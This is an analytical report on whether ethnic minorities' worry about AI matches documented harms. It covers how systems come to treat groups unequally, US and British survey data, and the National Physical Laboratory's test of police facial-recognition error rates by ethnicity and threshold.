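# Fear of AI among ethnic minority communities: where the concern comes from and whether it matches documented harms

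## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work once thought to need human judgement, such as recognising a face, estimating whether a borrower will repay or writing a letter. Public bodies and companies use these systems to make or inform decisions about people. Researchers, journalists and courts have found that some of these systems give worse results for members of ethnic minorities. In polls, members of those minorities report more worry than the wider public about certain uses of AI. How far this worry matches the findings of worse results is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because "AI" and "worry" each cover several different things.

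The United Nations Special Rapporteur on racism, Ashwini K.P. (2024), in *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance*, distinguishes predictive systems, which estimate a future event from past records, from recognition systems, which identify faces or objects, and from generative systems such as chatbots, which produce new text, images or sound. Some predictive systems are simple enough to work out on paper, such as a scoring formula that adds points for unpaid bills and subtracts them for years in the same job. *Inescapable AI*, a report by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, counts such formulas as AI, on the ground that today's tools descend from decades of automation that had already harmed poor communities. A stricter definition would exclude them. The broad definition suits the question here because people refused a benefit seldom know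 how sophisticated the software was and have little reason to care.

### How a system comes to treat groups unequally

The MIT computer scientists Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that "biased data", the usual explanation, groups together faults that need different remedies.

Engineers train most modern AI systems, which means they run a program over past examples and adjust it until its outputs fit them. If few of the examples come from one group, the program will often do worse on that group. Suppose a library installs a gate that opens when a camera recognises a member's face. The supplier trained the software on 10,000 photographs of members, 500 of them Black, and the gate fails to open for one Black member in twenty and one White member in two hundred. This can happen even when the sample matches the membership.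 If 5 per cent of members are Black, 500 photographs is their proportional share, but Suresh and Guttag point out that a representative sample can still hold too few examples of a small minority. Many real collections are also skewed. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million images, came from the United States and 2.1 per cent from India.

Designers can also choose the wrong target, which is the quantity the program predicts. What they care about often isn't recorded, so they use something that is recorded as a substitute. For example, a council that wants to repair its dampest flats first might have a program predict how many complaints each flat will generate. If tenants who speak little English complain less, their flats will rank lower on the list, however damp they are. In policing, arrests commonly stand in for crime, although police make more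 arrests in the communities they watch most closely.

More data will not fix a model trained to predict a flawed measure. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a program that rates job candidates, trained on scores from human assessors. He also adds more data on women, but the program still rates them as low as before because the problem was in the assessors' scores.

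Deleting ethnicity from the records also does little to help if other entries carry the same information. A lender might leave ethnicity out of its formula but deduct points for regular money transfers abroad because a designer took them for a sign of strained finances. Families with relatives overseas would then pay more for a loan even if they repaid as reliably as anyone else. Such an entry is a proxy for ethnicity. Ashwini K.P. cites credit scores as a real example. The campaign group Privacy International describes another in its *Case Study* on invisible discrimination, in which a landlord who advertises a flat only to people with certain musical tastes may unintentionally exclude whole sections of the population.

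An accurate tool can also do harm if its owner uses it only in certain places. For example, a railway company might use cameras to spot fare dodgers, but install them only at the ten stations that serve minority neighbourhoods. Even if the cameras had the same small rate of false alarms for every group, passengers at those stations would receive all the wrongful fines, and a laboratory test would find no fault with the cameras. Ashwini K.P. cites reports of police using AI to watch particular communities in this way. Staff may also use a tool for a purpose it wasn't designed for, as when a court uses a score for the risk of reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence. *ECHO* (2025), a paper on anticipating AI harms, adds that this kind of change in use often turns a tool meant to assist a person into one that decides alone.

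Documented harm means unequal treatment or unequal error that a test, an audit, a court, a regulator or a well-evidenced individual case has established. Showing how a system could discriminate does not meet that standard, and neither do people's own reports of discrimination by themselves. According to *Police discrimination and police distrust among ethnic minority adolescents in Germany*, researchers agree that such reports are likely to reveal real cases but also contain subjective readings of ambiguous situations.

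The same reports miss many cases. *Perceived Discrimination and Stigma*, a study of Arabs and Jews in northern Israel, explains that a person has to notice an event, interpret it as discriminatory and then report it, and the process can stop at any of these steps. *The cost of doubt*, an American study of people who are unsure whether they experienced discrimination, suggests that surveys under-record this uncertainty because it is subtle and depends on context. The documented record is therefore best read as a minimum.

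### What a worried answer can mean

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that she is worried about her hospital using AI to read scans. She may be expressing technophobia, a fear or dislike of technology in general, regardless of what a given system does or to whom. (Clinicians use the word for something more severe. Cleveland Clinic's *Technophobia* describes an overwhelming fear that can lead people to go to great lengths to avoid technology.) She may be expressing institutional distrust, because the hospital's staff once dismissed her mother's pain and she would distrust them whatever tool they used. Or she may have a use-specific concern, because she has read that this particular system misses more tumours in patients like her.

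Different changes would resolve each of these concerns. If the hospital scrapped the software and went back to radiologists alone, a technophobe would be reassured, but someone who distrusts the hospital would not. If it bought a scanner that worked equally well for everyone, only the patient who had objected to unequal performance would be satisfied.

Many polls ask about AI as a whole, and the answers depend heavily on how people feel about technology in general. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed World Values Survey responses from 40,960 people in 24 country samples, who were asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer. A person's view of AI as a whole is therefore weak evidence of what they think about face matching by the local police.

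The role of institutional distrust is less clear. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) argues that most people never assess individual AI systems, and instead trust, or don't trust, the rules and enforcement around them. The evidence for this is mixed. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) found that Americans' trust in the bodies that might develop or manage AI did not predict their support for developing it. Distrust can also lead people to welcome AI. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people may do so because they trust institutions to govern it, or because they distrust the humans it would replace. Their data cannot show which explanation applies, but the second could apply to a young man who expects a police officer to be prejudiced and would rather be watched by a camera.

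### Justified belief and accurate belief

A belief is justified when its holder has good reasons for it, and accurate when it matches the record. A belief can be one without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who had every reason to accept Newton's physics, although Einstein later showed it to be wrong. Someone who thinks the sky is blue because they read it in a horoscope has a true belief but no good reason for it.

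Whether a fear of AI is justified is a separate question from whether it is accurate. Suppose the police have stopped a man six times without cause. When he hears that the force has bought face-matching software, he expects it to misidentify Black men more often than White men. An independent test then finds equal error rates, so his belief was justified but inaccurate. In another city, a woman believes the same about her own force's software because she once saw a film about killer robots. The test there finds that the software does misidentify Black men far more often, so her belief was accurate, but the film gave her no good reason to hold it.

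*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical health insurer that raises premiums using an independently certified score for the risk of future illness. A customer may still be justified in distrusting the score because the company gains by overestimating risk, even if it does not actually do so. The customer might also believe that no machine should make such an important decision. That objection would hold whatever the score's error rate, and anyone who only compares concern with documented harm will miss it. Polls seldom record people's reasons, so comparing them with documented harms is a better way to judge whether concern is accurate than whether it is justified.

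### Four comparisons

Concern about AI matches documented harm when it is higher in the settings and groups where more harm has been documented, when it is about the harms that occurred, and when it changes as the record changes. Each of these conditions has to be checked with a separate comparison.

One way to test whether concern matches documented harm is to compare uses of AI and see whether people worry more about those with worse records. A general fear of technology would produce roughly equal concern about every use, from satellite navigation to fraud scoring. This comparison is fair only for uses that people have heard of.

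We can compare groups by taking a single use of AI and checking whether the people it has harmed most are also the most worried. Harm and concern must be measured in the same groups, since evidence that facial recognition makes more errors on Black faces gives no reason to expect extra concern among Polish migrants, for example. A match would only suggest that the harm causes the concern, because long-standing distrust of the police would produce the same pattern even if nobody knew anything about the software.

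The content of people's fears can also be compared with documented harms. Fear that facial recognition will lead to a false accusation matches something that has happened, while fear that the cameras will become conscious does not. Of the four comparisons, this one best separates concern about a system from general unease, but it works only if interviewers asked exactly what people were afraid of.

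If concern tracks harm, it should rise when a scandal comes to light and fall when a fault is fixed. This comparison over time is the hardest to make because few pollsters repeat the same question with large enough minority samples. A scandal and its press coverage also come at the same time, so a rise in concern could be a response to either.

### Whose concern

Ethnic minority communities differ from one another in how they view AI. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found Asian adults well ahead of every other group in their use of chatbots and their optimism about AI. An average across all minorities would have hidden that difference. The Asian sample represents only English speakers, which leaves out many recent immigrants.

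Ethnic categories also differ between countries. "Asian" in British surveys mostly means people with roots in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, while in the United States it includes large Chinese, Filipino and Vietnamese populations. Dutch debates about discrimination often concern people of Turkish, Moroccan, Surinamese or Caribbean descent, and Dutch official statistics classify residents by where they or their parents were born, not by race. A finding about Black Americans and American police cannot be applied to any of these groups without new evidence.

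An ethnic gap in concern may partly reflect differences in income. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) found that people on lower incomes were more likely to think the concerns about a technology outweighed its benefits, even after controlling for other demographic differences.

### The main positions

Ashwini K.P.'s report presents examples from policing, education and health care as clear evidence that AI already contributes to racial discrimination. On that view, people who worry about AI have noticed a real problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. However, evidence of harm does not show that the harm causes the worry. It can do so only if the people who worry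 know about it or have experienced something similar.

Others think the worry comes mostly from general distrust or from the press. In *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, the American lawyer Stewart Baker (2022) argued that recent improvements had shown that the disparities were largely the result of a couple of technical issues. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he called the remaining errors "small and getting smaller", thought a human check could make them insignificant, and complained of the harm done by "panic". *Facial Recognition and Fear*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, more tentatively raises the possibility that larger social narratives shape some of the American concern, and calls for research. But people can learn of a real problem from the press, so the source of a concern does not settle whether it is justified. Baker's argument depends on the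 error rates and on how well the human check works in practice.

A third view is that minorities are no more afraid of AI than White people are. Gottfried and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic adults were less likely than White adults to expect AI to harm society, though more likely to say they were not sure. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a survey of 1,330 American adults, found that being White made no difference to concern after controlling for factors such as trust in science and experience with chatbots. But it measured concern as the average of eight worries, from over-policing with facial recognition to kitten-shaped robots that teach small children to read, so the average could hide a difference on any one of them. Minorities may well be no more afraid of AI in general and still be more worried about particular uses of it.

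Work by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch suggests that there may be too little concern. Its *Algorithmic discrimination* observes that people subject to automated decisions are usually unaware of them, and the group says elsewhere that the resulting discrimination often goes unnoticed. The Ada Lovelace Institute survey lends this some support: 90 per cent of the British public had heard of facial recognition in policing, but only 18 per cent had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. If AlgorithmWatch is right, a lack of concern about a little-known system is no evidence that the system is harmless, and concern can be expected to rise sharply once someone exposes it.

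## Whether minority groups fear AI more than others: the national surveys

American surveys from 2026 do not show that ethnic minorities fear AI in general more than White people do. In February the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults what effect they expected AI to have on society and on themselves over the next 20 years. Gottfried and colleagues found that White adults were the most likely to expect a negative effect on society and Asian adults the least likely. The table gives their main results as percentages.

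| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian (English speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on society: negative | 43 | 36 | 35 | 24 |
| Effect on society: positive | 15 | 18 | 15 | 30 |
| Effect on society: equally both | 30 | 29 | 32 | 38 |
| Effect on society: not sure | 12 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Effect on oneself: negative | 33 | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| Effect on oneself: positive | 21 | 23 | 20 | 41 |
| Effect on oneself: equally both | 27 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
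| Effect on oneself: not sure | 18 | 24 | 27 | 10 |
| Uses chatbots | 46 | 49 | 49 | 70 |
| Uses chatbots daily | 20 | 26 | 24 | 47 |

Black adults were eight percentage points less likely than White adults to expect AI to harm society, but the same share of each group, 15 per cent, thought it would be good for society. Most of the gap comes from Black adults choosing "not sure" more often. When the question was about respondents' own lives, undecided answers account for the whole gap in negative answers. Hispanic adults were also undecided more often than White adults, although slightly more of them were positive.

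The gap between White adults and Black and Hispanic adults narrows when undecided respondents are left out. Among those who gave an opinion about AI's effect on society, about 49 per cent of White adults expected it to be negative, against 43 per cent of both Black and Hispanic adults. The Pew Research Center (2026) reports margins of error of 4.9 points for its 505 Black respondents and 4.4 points for its 683 Hispanic respondents, so a six-point gap is barely larger than chance could plausibly produce. The seven- and eight-point gaps among all respondents are slightly less likely to be due to chance.

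It isn't clear why more Black and Hispanic adults were undecided. Half of the people who had heard nothing at all about AI were unsure of its effect on society, compared with 8 per cent of those who had heard a lot. But Black and White adults were about equally likely to have heard a lot. Income may explain more of the difference. Nineteen per cent of lower-income adults were unsure, compared with 8 per cent of upper-income adults, and Black and Hispanic households have lower incomes on average.

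Age and politics, however, make the gap harder to explain. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group, with 48 per cent expecting AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35 per cent of those over 65. Democrats were more pessimistic than Republicans, by 43 to 37 per cent. Hispanic and Black Americans are younger on average than White Americans, and most Black voters are Democrats, so based on age and politics we would expect them to be more pessimistic than White Americans.

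Gottfried and colleagues found that the results for Asian adults held up after adjusting for gender, age, income and education. They describe no such adjustment for the smaller gap between White adults and Black or Hispanic adults, which might shrink or grow with one.

Chatbot use is also evidence against a general fear of AI among minority groups. Black and Hispanic adults use chatbots about as much as White adults do, and more of them turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice (15 per cent of Black adults and 13 per cent of Hispanic adults, compared with 7 per cent of White adults). But people who use AI don't necessarily trust it. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, found that 51 per cent of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21 per cent thought they could trust its information most or almost all of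 the time.

### Studies of trust in AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that non-White Americans trust AI more than White Americans do. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited 12,933 people to complete the sentence "AI is like" with their own metaphor, which produced 11,790 valid metaphors. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 types. The most common were a tool, a brain and a search engine, while only 57 people compared AI to a thief.

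Participants then answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about their willingness to use it. Non-White participants, and Black participants in particular, scored higher on both. Non-White participants were also more likely to compare AI to a genie or a god, while White participants more often chose a search engine.

The researchers used language models to score each metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they had a model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" scores high because "he is a teacher" sounds much more natural than "it is a teacher". For warmth and competence, the software compared each metaphor's meaning with lists of words people associate with each quality. Non-White participants' metaphors scored higher on all three measures.

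Cheng and colleagues found this surprising, given the evidence that AI systems often perform worse for non-White users. They also worried that people who think of AI as a genie may rely on it too much. Neither high trust nor high fear proves good judgement. If a system makes more mistakes with Black users, and they trust it more than other users do, their trust is misplaced.

Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The sample closely matched the American population in gender, ethnicity, education and age, but people who answer online surveys for pay are probably more comfortable with computers than other Americans. This would raise trust among White participants too, so it would create a racial gap only if wary Black Americans were less likely to join Prolific than equally wary White Americans. Pew avoids much of this problem by drawing its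 panel from a random sample of postal addresses and interviewing some members by telephone.

The trust questions were also fairly narrow, adapted from earlier work on how far people trust text written by AI rather than by a human. Someone can trust a chatbot to draft a letter and still expect AI to be bad for the country, so higher trust among Black participants does not contradict Pew's finding that Black adults are no more hopeful about AI's effect on society. The group differences are also modest compared with the differences between individuals. Ethnicity, gender, age, frequency of AI use and the date of the survey together explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust.

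In their May 2024 survey, Palm and colleagues found that race made no difference to how concerned people were about AI, whether they supported developing it, whether they thought its benefits outweighed its risks, or whether they expected its effects to be good or bad. On each of the four seven-point scales, being White changed the average answer by at most 0.06 of a point. The margin of error was about 0.2 of a point, so a large difference between White respondents and everyone else is unlikely.

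However, "everyone else" combined Black respondents, who were 14 per cent of the sample, with Asian and Hispanic respondents, so differences between these groups could have cancelled out. The adjustment for chatbot use could also hide a difference. If one group is less worried about AI because its members use chatbots more, adjusting for use would remove that difference from the results.

Some earlier studies found more wariness among Black Americans, but they asked about particular uses of AI. Palm and colleagues cite Robertson and colleagues (2023), who found that Black respondents were less likely to choose an AI system over a human for a medical diagnosis, and Beets and colleagues (2023), who found that Black respondents were more concerned that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks. But Schiff and colleagues (2023) found no difference between Black and White respondents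 in their trust in predictive policing, which uses past records to forecast crime.

### Why Asian Americans stand apart

Asian adults were the only group in Pew's February survey in which more people expected AI to be good for them (41 per cent) than bad (20 per cent). According to Gottfried and colleagues, 60 per cent of employed Asian adults use chatbots at work, compared with 36 or 37 per cent in each of the other groups. The Pew Research Center's tables show that 68 per cent of Asian adults have heard a lot about AI, compared with fewer than half of White, Black and Hispanic adults.

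Higher incomes and more education cannot fully explain the difference, which remained after Pew adjusted for them. Familiarity with AI could be part of the explanation. Palm and colleagues found that people who used tools such as ChatGPT more often were less concerned about AI and more supportive of its development, but the relationship could run either way, because people who already like AI are more likely to try it. Occupation, which Pew did not adjust for, could also play a part. Many Asian Americans work in computing, and a programmer may see AI very differently from a nurse with the same salary and education.

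Surveying only English speakers probably exaggerates the difference, because elderly immigrants who speak little English are likely to use chatbots less than their grandchildren do. Nobody can tell from this survey how large the exaggeration is.

Asian Americans also worry about AI, despite their optimism. AAPI Data (2026), a research organisation that studies Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, helped design a March 2026 survey that was also available in Chinese. Of those surveyed, 68 per cent thought the government should make preventing racial bias in AI a high priority. Majorities also wanted the government to stop AI systems from making final decisions about medical care (75 per cent) and educational placement (69 per cent).

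The AAPI Data survey shows that a group can be the most hopeful about AI and still want protection from discrimination by it. It does not show that Asian Americans are especially worried about bias, because it did not cover other groups. Most people will also agree if an interviewer suggests that the government should prevent something bad. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

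### Worries shared with the rest of the public

Most worries about AI in these polls are shared across the country. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five high-quality surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views in every one. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, while 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

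The belief that AI is moving too fast is among the most widely shared. In Pew's February survey, 63 per cent of adults held it, including majorities of White, Hispanic, Asian and Black adults. Black adults were, if anything, a little less likely to agree, with "more than half" doing so compared with "about six-in-ten or more" in the other groups. A September survey by the polling centre AP-NORC put the overall figure at 64 per cent, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The gap between Democrats and Republicans on this question was 22 points, far larger than any gap between White and Black adults in Pew's results.

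McClain and Park also found that 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. They reported the answers by age but not by ethnicity, so we cannot tell from their article whether some ethnic groups worry about jobs more than others. General concern about AI did vary by age. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026.

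Worries about privacy, medical AI and human survival are also common. In February, 71 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that more use of AI would make their personal information less secure. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60 per cent of adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

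Ethnicity is not an especially strong predictor of pessimism about AI compared with gender and age. In Pew's February survey, women were seven percentage points more likely than men to expect AI to harm society, about the same as the gap between White adults and Black or Hispanic adults. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults was 13 points. Among the ethnic gaps, only the one between Asian adults and everyone else was clearly larger than the gender gap.

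General polls are badly suited to detecting worry about unequal treatment, the concern that would set minority groups apart. Gottfried and colleagues report no question about discrimination. A Black woman who thinks AI will help doctors find new drugs, but will also make it harder for her son to get a job interview, might reasonably answer "equally positive and negative". A White man who expects better drugs and fewer jobs for everyone could give the same answer. The survey would record no difference between them, although only she is worried about racial discrimination.

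### What people have in mind when they answer

When people answer survey questions about AI, they probably have chatbots in mind more often than any other kind. In February the Pew Research Center asked respondents to name the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29 per cent named chatbots. Another 8 per cent named robots and science fiction, and 7 per cent named images and videos. Only 1 per cent named medicine, and 1 per cent named work. Too few people mentioned police surveillance or decisions about welfare benefits for either to have its own category.

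Researchers at Google studied these less visible systems several years before chatbots became popular. For *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Woodruff, Fox and colleagues (2018) held workshops and interviews with 44 Americans who were Black, Hispanic or of low socioeconomic status. They wanted to know how communities that might be affected by unfair algorithms felt about the problem. Most participants had not heard of algorithmic fairness. When they learned about it, many reacted negatively and connected it with the racial injustice and economic inequality they already knew about.

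Woodruff (2018) added in a talk on this research, *Public Perception of Algorithmic Fairness*, that participants tended to underestimate the size, complexity and influence of algorithmic systems. Participants also said that the fairness of a company's algorithms could substantially affect their trust in the company or its products.

Some people who answered "not sure" in Pew's survey may know ChatGPT well but not know that software also screens tenants and flags benefit claims. When asked to predict AI's effect over 20 years, they would have little to base an answer on besides their own use of a chatbot.

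Participants in Woodruff and colleagues' study connected unfair algorithms with unfairness they already knew from elsewhere, and a fear of technology does not explain that connection. However, the researchers raised the subject themselves, so the study cannot show how many people would have worried about it unprompted. It also had no comparison group of better-off White participants, who might have been just as upset. Some participants were included because of their class and others because of their race, so it is hard to separate the two.

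The participants may also have become more familiar with the subject since 2018. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 per cent in December 2022 to 48 per cent in February 2026, although it changed the question's wording slightly. But much of what people have heard in that time is about chatbots, so they may know little more than before about software that scores them without their knowledge.

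*From Translations to Chatbots* (2026), a more recent report by the civil rights organisation Advancing Justice – AAJC, examined how AI was affecting Asian American, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander communities and what they wanted from its regulation. Participants wanted to know how companies and agencies used their data and to have some control over it. The report also found that AI-generated misinformation was eroding trust and making it harder for people to reach essential resources.

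Advancing Justice – AAJC also found that the effects of chatbots varied widely by age, and concluded that using them could damage relationships between generations. For example, a teenager might take problems to a chatbot that he would once have taken to his grandmother. The organisation found that these communities' priorities had too little influence on AI policy. It campaigns on such issues and wrote the report to guide policymakers, so it had a reason to stress problems that new rules could address. Even so, these are specific complaints about data, false information and family life, and they are consistent with the frequent chatbot use in Pew's figures.

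### Whether minorities are more afraid

Black, Hispanic and Asian adults in the United States are not more afraid of AI in general than White adults. If every undecided respondent in Pew's February survey had come to expect AI to have a negative effect on society, the negative share would have been 55 per cent among White adults, 54 per cent among Hispanic adults and 53 per cent among Black adults. Black adults would be clearly more negative only if most of their undecided respondents came to expect a negative effect while most undecided White respondents did not. That could happen if news of discrimination reached undecided Black adults, but it had not happened by February 2026.

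The evidence does not extend to every minority. Pew's tables have no separate figures for Native Americans, and none of these surveys covers Roma in Europe, Māori in New Zealand or people of Bangladeshi descent in Britain.

In the United States, however, the surveys weaken the explanation that minorities sometimes worry more about a particular use of AI because they fear technology more in general. If that were why Black Americans objected to a diagnostic tool, they should also be more negative than White Americans about AI as a whole, and they are not. Some people in every group fear technology, but this cannot explain a difference between groups unless the fear is more common in the group that worries more. The more likely explanation is the tool itself, the institution that uses it, or what people have heard about either.

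## Police facial recognition in Britain

Black and Asian people in Britain worry more than the wider public about police use of facial recognition, but are more positive about chatbots. Both findings come from a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. The researchers asked 3,513 people about eight uses of AI. They recruited extra Black and Asian respondents so that they could report on each group, and the final sample included 198 Black and 433 Asian people.

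Fifty-seven per cent of Black respondents and 52 per cent of Asian respondents were fairly or very concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39 per cent of the public as a whole. But 80 per cent of each group thought that large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were beneficial, compared with 63 per cent of the public. Asian respondents were also less concerned than average about robots that help care for patients (49 against 58 per cent). This pattern suggests that the greater concern about facial recognition does not come from a general fear of technology.

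Most people who worry about police facial recognition also see a use for it. Ninety-one per cent of the public thought it beneficial, the highest figure for any of the eight uses of AI, and two-thirds expected it to identify wanted criminals and missing people more accurately than police officers do. After allowing for age, income and other differences, Asian respondents saw a more favourable balance of benefits against concerns than others did for most uses, but not for facial recognition. Black respondents saw a less favourable balance for most uses, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

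The survey also asked people to choose from a list of specific fears about police facial recognition, and 54 per cent of the public chose the risk that the police would falsely accuse innocent people. The institute's report gives conflicting figures for Black and Asian respondents, with 66 and 62 per cent in its summary but 62 and 61 per cent in its main text. The 66 per cent may be an error, because the main text gives the same figure for Black respondents who feared that police would rely too heavily on the technology. Either way, both groups feared false accusations more than the public did, by between 7 and 12 percentage points. NatCen, a British social research organisation, found a political gap at least as large, with 63 per cent of people on the left and 45 per cent on the right sharing this fear.

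Asian respondents were about as likely as the public to worry about over-reliance on the technology (58 and 57 per cent), and only Black respondents stood out. All groups were about equally likely to fear that the police would share their personal information.

### How a search works

British police use facial recognition in two main ways. Retrospective facial recognition searches stored photographs for a face after an event, while live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The two use different software and expose different people to mistakes.

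The government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test explains how a retrospective search works. A trained operator submits a picture of an unknown person, from a source such as a shop's CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media, to the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Software from the German company Cognitec scores how similar the face is to each stored face and returns the photographs that score above a set threshold. The operator then decides whether any of these shows the same person. If the operator finds a match, an investigating officer checks it again and looks for other evidence, because police must treat the match as a lead and not as proof. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

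A threshold is necessary because the person in the picture may never have been in custody. Without one, the software would still return the closest faces, all belonging to the wrong people. A high threshold prevents most of these false matches but also makes the software miss some people who are in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match.

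### What the test found

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how staff searched about 180,000 police custody photographs for 401 people, mostly actors and extras, using pictures from a 2022 Metropolitan Police dataset. The custody photographs included roughly 30,000 of each sex from each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). The staff ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not.

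Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. Ethnic differences appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold and searched for people who were not in the database. The table uses the laboratory's percentages to show how many of every 1,000 such searches would wrongly return someone in each ethnic group. The last row shows how often the software would find a person who was in the database.

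| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches: White | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 24 | 116 |
| False matches: Asian | 0 | 2 | 40 | 186 | 437 |
| False matches: Black | 0 | 6 | 55 | 237 | 510 |
| False matches: White women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| False matches: Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| False matches: Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| Right person found: everyone | 919 | 974 | 990 | 995 | 998 |

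When police search for people who are not in the database, with the threshold at 0.80, they should expect no false matches, or perhaps one, per 1,000 searches for White people, compared with 40 for Asian people and 55 for Black people. Almost all of the false matches for Black people involve women, with 99 expected per 1,000 searches for Black women and 4 per 1,000 for Black men. Among Asian people, the rate was higher for men (53 per 1,000) than for women (30 per 1,000), but that difference could be due to chance.

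The gap between White people and the other two groups is far too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. A rate of 0.4 per 1,000 probably reflects a single false match among the White participants, so one more or one fewer would greatly change the ratio behind any claim that Black people face "a hundred times" the risk. The ratio also depends on the threshold. At 0.70, the rate for Black people is only about four times that for White people, but the software would return a false match in half of all searches for Black people who are not in the database.

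Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes every false match in the test but creates a different inequality, because the software then finds 98 per cent of the Asian people who are in the database, 91 per cent of the White people and 87 per cent of the Black people. Contrary to what most critics fear, it would miss Black suspects more often than White ones.

A false match in a retrospective search harms someone whose photograph is in the database, and who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same ethnic group as the unknown person in the picture, because the software tends to confuse people who look alike. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the ethnic mix of false matches if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. With a threshold of 0.70, about 25 per cent of the top false matches would be Black people and 31 per cent Asian people, compared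 with about 10 per cent and 8 per cent in the arrest figures it used. The real shares of false matches are probably smaller, because the test database contained equal numbers of each group and the national one presumably contains mostly White people.

Error rates in police use may be higher or lower than in the test. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The participants also posed for clear photographs, and a blurred CCTV image may produce different scores. The test is therefore good evidence of unequal error, but it does not measure how many people the police have wrongly suspected.

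### The setting the police chose

The laboratory's report does not state which threshold the police use. According to the government's *Summary*, the software at the police setting found the right person in over 99 per cent of the test searches where that person was in the database. The laboratory measured 97.4 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0 per cent at 0.80, so the police setting was probably 0.80 or lower. The test found large ethnic differences at those settings.

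Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to council documents, the share of searches returning a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

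The council's figure for that fall counts all potential matches together, so it doesn't show whether the lost matches were mostly correct or mostly wrong. If they were mostly correct, the higher threshold was letting many offenders escape and the forces had a serious reason to object, but if they were mostly wrong, the forces were asking to return to a setting that flagged more innocent people as suspects. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed most of the false matches and fewer than 2 per cent of the correct ones. But CCTV images are often poor, so the police could lose many more correct matches in practice.

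The Home Office had known of the problem even longer. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the minister Sarah Jones said that her department received draft findings of potential bias in March 2024. It published them 21 months later. According to another answer in the same source, one chief constable sets the threshold for every force, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it. Wilding and Boffey asked the Home Office and the council for the current threshold, and both refused to give it.

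When it published the test, the Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". That wording is hard to reconcile with the table if the police were using a threshold of 0.80 or lower. The department also said trained staff check every match, that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and that it had bought a new algorithm. Independent testing had found settings at which the new algorithm showed no significant difference between groups. The Home Office planned to try it in early 2026, and the police kept using the old one in the meantime.

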